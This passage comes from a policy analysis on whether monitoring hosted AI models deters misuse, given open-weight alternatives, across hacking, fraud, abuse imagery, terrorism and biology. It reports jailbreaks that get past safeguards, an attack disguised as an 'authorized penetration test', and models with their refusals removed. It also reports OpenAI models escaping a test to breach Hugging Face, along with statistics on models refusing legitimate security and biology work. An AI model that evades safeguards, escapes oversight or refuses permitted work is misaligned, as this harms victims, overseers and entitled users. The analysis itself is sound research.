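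The window formula also applies to monitoring if τ is redefined as the time until another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model, since a provider that never publishes its weights doesn't choose when the window closes. λS should then cover only the ways attackers might get the capability sooner, such as theft or resold access, because including the open-weight release would count it twice.

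This change exposes a weakness in Commey's assumption that the two groups acquire substitutes independently and at constant rates, because a new open-weight model reaches everyone on the same day. Delays with the same average length can differ in value. If attackers have to wait exactly six months for the model and have no other source, defenders with a μ of 2.5 have a 0.71 probability of finishing in time. If attackers' waiting time is random and averages six months, the probability is about 0.56, because some attackers get a substitute very early.

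Commey also treats substitutes as all-or-nothing, which hides differences between tasks. A single open-weight release can end defenders' time to prepare for one kind of attack while they still have time to prepare for another. GLM-5.2's lag was four months on short hacking tasks and roughly seven on the long intrusion. At the same deployment rate, and if attackers have no earlier source, defenders have a 57% chance of finishing within four months and a 77% chance of finishing within seven.

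The model also leaves out what attackers learn from defenders. Repairs to free software are usually public, and in the Firefox experiments GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks before users had received the repairs. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that keeping a flaw secret until its repair is ready now gives less protection, because AI agents can build an attack from public clues. A repair can therefore increase the danger for people who are slow to install it.

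### What defenders did with early access

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month these organizations had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Palo Alto Networks' next release contained over five times as many fixes as usual.

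Mozilla shows what a well-prepared defender can do. It fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) report in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity and fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources that April. Mozilla could handle the extra reports because it already had automated systems for testing, removing duplicates and checking repairs.

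Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Two months later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview on Anthropic's exploit-building test, though not on Epoch AI's broader index. The organizations that joined in June may therefore have had a very short head start against some kinds of attack.

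By late August, customers with business accounts could have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their own code. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), they receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't instruct the model directly. This access speeds up defenders while giving attackers less to misuse. Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

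Some of the defensive work didn't need the restricted model. In three weeks, companies used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code.

### How quickly do maintainers repair the flaws?

Open-source projects have been much slower to repair flaws. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found. It had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers, who had repaired 629, or 12% of those reported. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966, and Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the pace.

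In May, the same page showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 repairs, as quoted by Openwall (2026). Between the two dates, maintainers repaired 532 more flaws, while the number still open rose from 1,499 to 4,458. If reports arrived steadily, the repair rate was about 0.4 a year for each open flaw, far below Commey's baseline of 2.5. With a six-month window and adversaries who need six months on average, this lower rate cuts the chance of repairing a flaw in time from 0.50 to 0.12. If nearly all the new reports arrived just before November, the rate could be almost 1 a year, which would raise the chance to only about 0.25.

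These estimates are probably too pessimistic for dangerous flaws. By late May, maintainers had repaired about 14% of the high- and critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported, but only about 2% of the others. Many of the later reports also had no outside review, so some of the reported flaws may need no repair. But a flaw counts as repaired once maintainers release a repair, and Anthropic notes that this doesn't mean users have widely installed it.

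Anthropic also said in May that repairing a serious flaw took two weeks on average. That figure presumably covers only completed repairs, so it leaves out the slow ones. Maintainers usually have much longer, because by convention finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner. If maintainers used the full 90 days, a four-month buffer would leave users only about a month to install the repair.

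The security company VulnCheck is more critical, and its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs, 15 of them since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck used the status labels in Anthropic's list of individual flaws, while Anthropic's total of 629 includes repairs by maintainers who never replied to a report. The higher figure is probably the better estimate. VulnCheck sells data about flaws, as KIberblick notes, and Anthropic sells the model that finds them.

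VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 officially catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But defenders may have repaired the flaws before attackers found them, so the low number doesn't show whether the head start worked or was unnecessary.

Maintainers are short of time, and faster discovery of flaws can make that worse. KIberblick reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, spent hours checking five flaws that Mythos had reported as confirmed. Only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript software. The OpenJS Foundation, which handles security reports for many of those projects, paused that work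 from September 17 to October 6 to give people a rest. No emergency came up, but the pause used almost three weeks of whatever buffer there was.

Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of repairing flaws into finding candidates, checking them, showing how serious they are, preparing repairs, and reviewing and shipping them. AI has made the first step much cheaper. If finding a flaw costs $100 and everything else costs $900, free discovery would save only a tenth of the total. It could even raise the total if it produced many more false reports to check. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* likewise concludes that finding flaws faster has not led to faster repairs.

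### Do the months go to waste?

*Monday AI Radar 21* includes an estimate that publishing Mythos's weights in February 2026, or soon after its announcement, would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the delay was worth billions. The argument is strongest during a sudden jump in capability, when a model a few months older can do much less.

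The release of GLM-5.3 offers a partial test. By early October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, which counts against the most alarming estimates. But by then the largest software companies had had several months to fix their software, so this doesn't show what would have happened if the weights had come out in February.

Others think restriction was no longer useful by June. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Uren takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking capabilities from malicious users. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects instead that concentrating on who can use advanced models may divert money and political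 attention from upgrading weak infrastructure. If so, a restriction meant to reduce λS would reduce μ, the speed at which defenders act.

Both sides can be right about different systems. Suppose better monitoring raises the average time adversaries need from six months to twelve. Over a six-month window, the chance of protection then rises from 0.93 to 0.96 for software whose users get repairs in two weeks on average. For equipment that takes three years on average to repair, it rises from 0.10 to 0.12. Organizations that need a few months, such as those in Commey's baseline, gain the most, with their chance rising from 0.50 to 0.59.

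Those organizations would gain even more by installing repairs faster. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises automating updates wherever an occasional outage is acceptable, because "delay is now the primary risk". Owners of equipment that nobody will update in time can still use the months to add protections that don't depend on a repair, such as stricter default settings, a second login check, and logs that reveal a break-in.

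## Does the answer differ for biology, fraud and abusive images?

The answer differs by type of misuse. Local models can do most of what fraudsters need, and committed offenders who make sexual images of children already prefer them. In both cases, monitoring mainly holds back people who wouldn't bother to set up a local model. There is less evidence on terrorism and biological weapons, but the possible harm from a biological attack is so large that even a small reduction in risk could matter a lot.

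### Fraud and propaganda

In February 2026, OpenAI described a romance scam it called "Date Bait", which very likely originated in Cambodia and probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers bought social media ads for a fake dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to Telegram. There, workers using ChatGPT and software connected to OpenAI's API kept the conversation going. A "mentor" then pressed each victim to pay for increasingly expensive "missions".

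The gang also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports estimating how much each victim could still pay. The scammers' messages suggest they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

When OpenAI banned the accounts, the gang lost access to the models it used for translation, record-keeping and automated conversations. None of these tasks needs one of the best models. A small model running on a gaming graphics card could probably do most of them, and another company's hosted model could do them all. The ads, the Telegram accounts and the bank accounts that received the money were outside OpenAI's control.

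Suppose the scam took $5,000 a day, of which $1,000 depended on AI, and the gang needed three days to connect another model. The ban would then prevent $3,000 of fraud. A social network may be able to do more than an AI company, because removing the ads could cut off new victims and threaten the whole $5,000 a day.

OpenAI similarly found that targeted ads seem to have been a key driver of engagement with the Date Bait scam, and that in the Rybar propaganda campaign, the size of an account's audience mattered more than the text of its posts. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its product was not decisive, and it says scams are hard to compare because the evidence is fragmentary. But the Rybar posts are a fairly good test, since the same model wrote all of them.

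A second scam, "False Witness", also very likely from Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers who could recover it. They most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, but also to make fake membership cards for lawyers' associations, which an ordinary image editor could produce.

AI could matter more to fraud if it let a gang replace most of its workers. Banning the gang from a hosted model would then stop more of its business, and running thousands of conversations on a local model would take more hardware. Date Bait was only partly automated and still had separate departments for finding targets, receiving them and supervising staff.

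### Sexual images made without consent

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds sexual images of children online and works to get them removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that open-source models running on offenders' own machines remain their "tool of choice". On dark-web forums, offenders advise each other against hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine because they fear that a company could keep their data and trace them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use hosted models.

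These people have moved to local models without waiting for a ban, as the earlier model of attackers who choose in advance predicts. In that example, the penalty was 20, roughly the nuisance of losing an account, and an attacker with a good local substitute abandoned the hosted model once the chance of detection passed 25%. If the penalty is prison, scored as 1,000, the threshold falls to about 3%. Even a provider that catches few offenders can therefore drive the careful ones away, leaving almost none of them to ban.

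Offenders who make abusive images lose some quality when they move to local models. IWF cites an estimate that open-source models trail hosted ones by several months, and says the gap is narrowing. The gap may no longer matter for simple images, because IWF's analysts now see almost no faults in them. Complex videos still have visible errors, so a better model would make more difference there.

In 2025, IWF counted 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, up from 13 in 2024. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that open-source video models became much more widely available that year. The timing suggests that these models contributed to the increase, but the count also depends on where analysts look and what the public reports. It may also be too low, because analysts record a video as AI-generated only when its source or the data attached to the file indicates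 that it is. The count also misses most material that offenders keep offline or share over encrypted networks.

A casual user who makes a fake nude of a classmate on impulse is unlikely to install and adapt a local model. In South Korea, where thousands of fake sexual images circulated in 2024, more than 80% of the people police arrested over them were teenagers. In a Spanish case from 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and 11 boys had helped to make or spread the images.

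A hosted service that refuses such a request may therefore prevent the image altogether, unless the user can easily find an app that makes it. If the gap is small, the earlier formula gives 82% of the harm prevented when a fifth of blocked users switch, and 28% when four-fifths do. The true figure may be closer to 28% where nudify apps are easy to find, because they require no technical skill.

Many of these substitutes depend on companies that could intervene. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) describes abusive material on AI companion sites, where users chat with invented characters, and in ads on mainstream social media. The companion sites could check what their models produce, and the social networks could reject the ads.

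The same reasoning applies to fake sexual images of adults. Bengio and colleagues report that there is still limited systematic data on how common and how severe these images are, as with AI-assisted scams, so nobody can say what share of the harm comes from casual users.

### Terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism tested whether AI models would help terrorists, grading nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. About a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond what someone could find with an ordinary search. Adam Hadley, who directs the organization, reported the results in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

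Closed models were not consistently safer than open-weight ones. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The clearest difference was between ordinary models and two copies altered to remove their refusals, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

The ordinary models' refusals also varied with the topic and with the user's stated purpose or role. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about planning and avoiding detection. Overall, compliance rose from 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher.

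The test asked each question only once, so a persistent user would probably get more help. But most of the models were open-weight, so the overall average is a poor guide to how often closed models help. The test also didn't measure everything a provider does. Even if a model answers a dangerous question, the provider's investigators may notice the account later.

It is harder to say whether terrorists would switch models. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which people used AI as an assistant in a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, though some or all of those people might have died without the AI. These totals do not separate hosted tools from local ones.

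In an article that Hadley discusses, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They point out that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to obtain. Hadley agrees with most of this, but replies that a powerful local model with its refusals removed fits that description well, and that no company can monitor or withdraw it.

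That reply is more convincing for small models than for the best ones. Hadley acknowledges that Kimi K3 is too large for home hardware, and that removing a model's refusals can make it perform worse. An attacker who used an unmonitored host instead would have to trust that host.

Hadley is most concerned about people who radicalize themselves online. Some of them may talk to a familiar chatbot for months before they plan anything, and never think of it as a tool they could replace. Monitoring seems most promising for these people, because someone who never looks for a local model won't use one to get around a ban. An organized group that already takes care to hide its communications is more likely to avoid hosted models from the start.

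### How close open-weight models come in biology

Open-weight models were close to closed ones on some biology tests in 2025. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained copies of it to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats, to estimate the worst that somebody else could do with the weights. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even these copies did worse than o3, its closed model. But Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the difference at only 1.2 percentage points on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and notes that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably.

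Newer open-weight models outscore human experts on several such tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them, including the company's own Beam. On 107 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, GLM-5.2 got 56.4% entirely right, while experts got 21.1%. On 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, every model scored between 48.3% and 61%. The expert baseline was 31%, higher than the median expert's score on questions in their own field.

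The five best models on the pathogen test were within one percentage point of each other, so someone who lost access to one of them would have several replacements. Reflection AI did not include closed models in the comparison, so its results don't measure the capability gap between hosted and local models. The tests measure knowledge, so a model that answers written questions better than an expert may still fail to guide a beginner through an experiment.

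The French nonprofit SaferAI compared open-weight and closed models on biology and hacking tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and that it refused none of the tasks in either field.

CAISI found a smaller difference in refusals. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, but less often than the other Chinese ones. Publicly known tricks for getting around its refusals often made its answers less detailed. CAISI measured only whether a model answered and in how much detail, so some answers could have been wrong.

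Hosted models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks" for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many topics. xAI and Google can fix these weaknesses for every user at once.

### How much does AI help beginners?

Two studies from February 2026 seem to disagree. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the leading closed models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

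*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the beginners with AI were still wrong most of the time. The models alone often did better than the people using them, which suggests the participants didn't know how to get the best answers from them.

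Both results could be right, since it is easier to help someone answer a question than to help them do an experiment. But so few people finished the laboratory work that the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it 2.6 times. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, says that a large effect is unlikely but that measuring the effect precisely would take a bigger sample. People with AI did get further through the intermediate steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it.

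A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that newer models might help more. It examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original study had counted 56 people with AI as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which seemed to show that they lacked practical skill. But only 29 had used the right materials and method in their final attempt, so the success rate for the practical part could have been as high as 41%. Wrong advice from the models explained part of the failure, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

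Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that society should not rely on attackers' lack of laboratory experience for protection. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that helped write the analysis of the participants' conversations and develops many of the tests in this field. SecureBio's scientists know the laboratory work well, but the argument that practical skill is a weak barrier doesn't by itself show how much AI helps people get past it.

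Both February studies used closed models that were more than a year old by December 2026. That is longer than any recent estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so the best open-weight models can probably help beginners at least as much as those models did. New trials take a long time to run. The laboratory study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), so its models were already out of date when the results came out.

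*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more from AI models than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. These trained users are probably also better at finding and using a replacement for a hosted model, so they may be among the people whom a ban affects least.

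### When a tiny chance of disaster justifies monitoring

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. Acting without proof can be reasonable, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a hosted model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $100 million a year. If monitoring stops half of the potential attackers, nine-tenths of those switch to a local model, and the local model supplies 90% of the uplift, monitoring prevents $9.5 million of expected harm a year. That is only 19% of the $50 million it blocks on the hosted model, but it could still be far more than the monitoring costs.

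The developer doesn't need to be sure there is a gap. If g is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the expected benefit is the same $9.5 million, because the harm prevented rises in proportion to g.

A small gap between hosted and local models at each step can also become a larger one over a long project. Suppose a project has six steps, each of which succeeds 80% of the time with the hosted model and 75% of the time with the local one. The whole project would succeed about 26% of the time with the hosted model and 18% with the local one. If it would almost certainly fail without AI, the local model raises the chance of success by about a third less than the hosted model does.

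The argument weakens as the local model improves. If the local model is just as good as the hosted one, the benefit in the first example falls from $9.5 million to $5 million, all of it from the tenth of blocked attackers who give up. If every blocked attacker switches to the local model instead, the benefit is zero, even if the attack would do $100 trillion of damage. A larger possible disaster makes any reduction in risk more valuable, but in this case monitoring doesn't reduce the risk.

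Someone prepared to spend months on a biological weapon would probably also spend a few days finding another model. Monitoring therefore helps mainly if hosted models remain better than local ones at some necessary part of the work, or if the provider notices the person early enough to alert the authorities. Expert tests are no longer much evidence of such an advantage, because open-weight models already score so highly on them.

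The table compares the four kinds of misuse. Its entries for switching and prevention are judgments based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured either directly.

| Kind of misuse | Gap between hosted and local models | Readiness to switch | What monitoring plausibly prevents | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and propaganda | Close to zero for writing and translation | High for organized gangs and state groups, lower for casual fraudsters | A few days of disruption to a gang, and some casual fraud | Moderate: detailed cases, but mostly from one provider and with unverified losses |
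| Sexual images made without consent | Small for simple images, larger for complex videos | Committed offenders have already switched; casual users may move to easy apps | Impulsive misuse by people who don't find such an app | Good on committed offenders' choice of tools, weak on casual users |
| Terrorism | Probably small for advice and planning | Probably high for organized groups, lower for people who radicalize alone | Some help to individuals who use familiar chatbots | Weak: one pilot test and a few dozen cases |
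| Biological weapons | A few months on tests, unknown for real laboratory work | Probably high for anyone committed to a long project | A small share of a very large possible harm | Moderate on models' knowledge, weak on help in the laboratory, almost none on switching |

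## What do providers learn from watching, and what do legitimate users lose?

A provider that investigates misuse can learn whom the attackers are targeting, how they work and which accounts they run elsewhere. But its safeguards hinder legitimate work by security researchers and biologists. In a May 2026 test, two leading closed models refused most requests about harmless human proteins.

### What an account can reveal

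OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned, both probably run from China. One group posed as Americans who blamed AI data centers for rising electricity bills. The other attacked American tariffs and technology policy.

The first group asked ChatGPT to write and edit its work reports, which described how it hoped to avoid detection on Facebook. It planned to build believable everyday personas, keep backup accounts and separate its accounts' activity so the accounts would not look coordinated. The prompts also named people the group wanted to harass, including the Chinese dissident Li Ying. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. Facebook would have had trouble learning most of this from the posts alone.

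OpenAI also matched ChatGPT's output to posts on X. This connected the second group to accounts that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been compromised, although none of those accounts seemed to post text written by ChatGPT.

The findings probably prevented little harm, because most of the posts got little or no response and X seems to have suspended some of the accounts without OpenAI's help.

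A better example of useful intelligence comes from GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the Chinese state-backed hackers who used Claude Code against 30 organizations. Just Security, an online journal, argues that Anthropic could discover and stop the group only because the hackers used a closed model. That is hard to prove, since a victim might have noticed eventually. But Anthropic could see more than a victim could, for example how the hackers divided the work between Claude and people. According to Lawfare, Claude did the hands-on hacking, while people approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. The US government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out in February.

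Anthropic said it spent ten days mapping the campaign, during which it banned accounts, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned an arrest in these cases, and American police would have struggled to make one if the operators were in China. Monitoring is more likely to lead to warnings for victims and information for other companies. OpenAI notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, so each company usually sees only part of an operation.

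### Are attacks harder to trace when the model's maker stays silent?

Kang Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues in *Dark models* (2026) that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop than attacks using Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Lee says this is because the Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their products.

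One of Lee's examples is an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. Over four days, a tool running up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream reconstructed the attack but could not determine which model the attackers had used, so nobody could ask a provider to close the attackers' account, if they had one.

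Lee's argument covers two situations that call for different remedies. DeepSeek can see the requests hackers send to its own servers, as the hacker in Zhuhai did, and could start reporting what it finds. When hackers run DeepSeek's weights on their own machines, the company can't see their requests and so has nothing to report.

Investigators can also trace hackers without a provider's help. In June 2026, the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held attack scripts, the hackers' logs and victims' source code, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). The logs and scripts showed that the hackers had used both Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lee also reports that the US Justice Department seized the web domains of a Chinese hacking contractor in August, though the contractor had operated since 2018.

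The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that a model's developer may be able to identify an intruder when the victim cannot. Hugging Face reconstructed the intruder's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events, but it could not identify the model. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which had escaped from a test. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realized this only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. OpenAI had failed to watch an internal test, not a customer, but the case shows that a company can have the evidence in its records without looking at it.

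Lee is therefore most convincing about identifying the model. Investigators can still trace an attacker through their servers, mistakes and stolen data, but they have fewer clues.

### Ban the account or keep watching?

Once a provider bans an attacker, it can no longer see what the attacker does. Delaying the ban may reveal more victims and accomplices, but the attacker continues to do damage using the provider's model.

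The capability gap affects this choice. Suppose an attacker does $10,000 of extra damage a day with a hosted model and has an 80% chance of switching to a local model if banned. By the earlier formula, an immediate ban would prevent $92,000 of damage over ten days if the gap is large (g = 0.9) and $28,000 if it is small (g = 0.1). If ten more days of evidence are worth $50,000, the provider should ban the attacker at once when the gap is large and keep watching when it is small.

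Real providers have good reasons to ban sooner than this suggests. They rarely know how much damage an attacker is doing, and the evidence is useless if nobody acts on it. A company that knowingly let a customer rob people would struggle to defend that choice to the victims. For a possible biological attack, the loss from waiting too long could exceed the value of almost any evidence.

A provider can sometimes compromise by refusing dangerous requests but leaving the account open. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying. When the second group asked for a system to monitor public opinion, it gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. OpenAI does not say whether it kept the accounts open on purpose. If OpenAI had banned the user who planned the campaign against Takaichi as soon as the model refused to help, it would not have seen the later status report.

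The companies disclose little about how they make this decision. OpenAI does not say when it first noticed the two groups or how long it waited before banning them. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it found them, while it was still mapping the campaign, but did not explain how it weighed gathering more evidence against allowing more harm. A detailed public rule might help attackers judge how long they can operate before a ban, though the companies could publish the average time between detection and a ban without that risk.

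### How often do hosted models refuse legitimate work?

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to be useful. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, but none about reading logs.

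The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they had permission and 11.6% of requests from students who did not say so. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of permission, the refusal rate for those requests fell to 13.7%. The models had some reason to be suspicious, because attackers can make the same claim. The attackers in Taiwan got past their model's safeguards by calling the attack an "authorized penetration test".

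That study used models from 2024, so its percentages do not describe current ones. More recent evidence is patchier. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its test. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), security researchers complained in April 2026 that Claude Code sometimes rejected even simple follow-up messages because of something earlier in the conversation, which forced them to start again.

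Anthropic has since loosened some of these controls. MINT Research (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the hacking classifiers on Claude Opus 5, released in July, to intervene 85% less often than those on Fable 5. The classifiers allow users to look for flaws in source code but still restrict penetration testing and exploit building. The 85% figure does not show how many of the earlier interventions were mistakes or how many attackers now get through.

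Biologists have more systematic data. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 47 sets of protein-design requests. Each set kept the task the same but changed the protein from a harmless human one to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous organism. They also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful aim. The table shows the percentage each model refused.

| Model | Weights available? | Harmless protein | Dangerous organism or toxin | Openly harmful request |
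|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 76.6 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 57.9 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Grok 4.20 | No | 3.0 | 81.7 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Yes | 91.5 | 95.3 | 100 |
| GLM-5 | Yes | 0.4 | 8.9 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Grok 4.20 refused every openly harmful request and very few harmless ones, so a provider does not have to block most ordinary biology to block the worst requests. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless requests, and its successor refused more than twice as many. The successor gained nothing in the other two columns, where Opus 4.6 had already refused everything. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of 52 models, also found that a model can refuse more of the dangerous questions without refusing more of the harmless ones.

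The refusals in the fourth column are harder to judge, because a scientist may want a protein that binds to a toxin to make an antidote. Some of those refusals were probably mistakes too. Although Kimi K2.6 refused more harmless requests than any other model, a biologist with the right hardware could run a copy with its refusals removed.

The filters may also miss the people they are meant to stop. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 tasks adapted from published research with 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard, for example in an attached file describing a toxin. Nearly all of the 16 combinations of model and software tested refused the published research more often than the concealed hazards. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for the published research and from 1% to 62% for the concealed hazards. Most refusals came from the provider's filters,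 which seemed to react to words such as "pathogen" before the model had examined the data.

Wintermute and colleagues do not regard every refusal of published research as an error, since some of it could also be misused. But a filter that reacts mainly to wording burdens a scientist who describes the work openly more than an attacker who hides its purpose. In the formula, such a filter increases the burden on legitimate users while doing little to raise d, the share of attackers stopped.

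### Legitimate users who switch

Anthropic's hosted models Opus and Fable refused to do much of the analysis of the break-in at Hugging Face, Forlini reports. Hugging Face explains in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to its own copy of GLM-5.2 and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

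Hugging Face advises other defenders to test a capable local model before they need one. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hugging Face's business is distributing open-weight models, so it has the hardware and expertise to follow its own advice.

The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes a less urgent case, in which the newsletter's team wanted a security review of its own open-source project. The team tried Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but one stopped early and the other proposed handing the work to a weaker model, so the team switched models.

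Both groups have unusual technical skill, and two anecdotes aren't enough to estimate how many defenders switch. But the anecdotes show that refusals can push defenders toward open-weight models, giving those models more legitimate users with a reason to oppose restrictions on them. The Next Web reports a dispute over whether that helps defenders overall. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics within a week as a gang can.

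Privacy is another reason to leave hosted models. Hugging Face ran the model itself, so the attacker's data, including stolen passwords, stayed on the company's systems. The company considered this a second benefit, not its reason for switching. A law firm or hospital might choose a local model for privacy alone, but there is no good figure for how many customers have left because of monitoring.

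### Vetted access

Providers can reduce wrongful refusals by checking who a customer is instead of guessing from each request. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes the hacking classifiers for security professionals. Anyone can use Claude to review code or find flaws in their own source code, but work such as analyzing malware may trigger a block. Anthropic invites professionals whose work is blocked to apply to the program.

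The program now has three levels of access. According to Anthropic, organizations that use the API or an enterprise plan can apply for any of them, while customers on cheaper plans are eligible for one called Defense Access. Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. The newsletter suggests that published work tied to a known organization counts in an applicant's favor, which could disadvantage students and unpaid volunteers.

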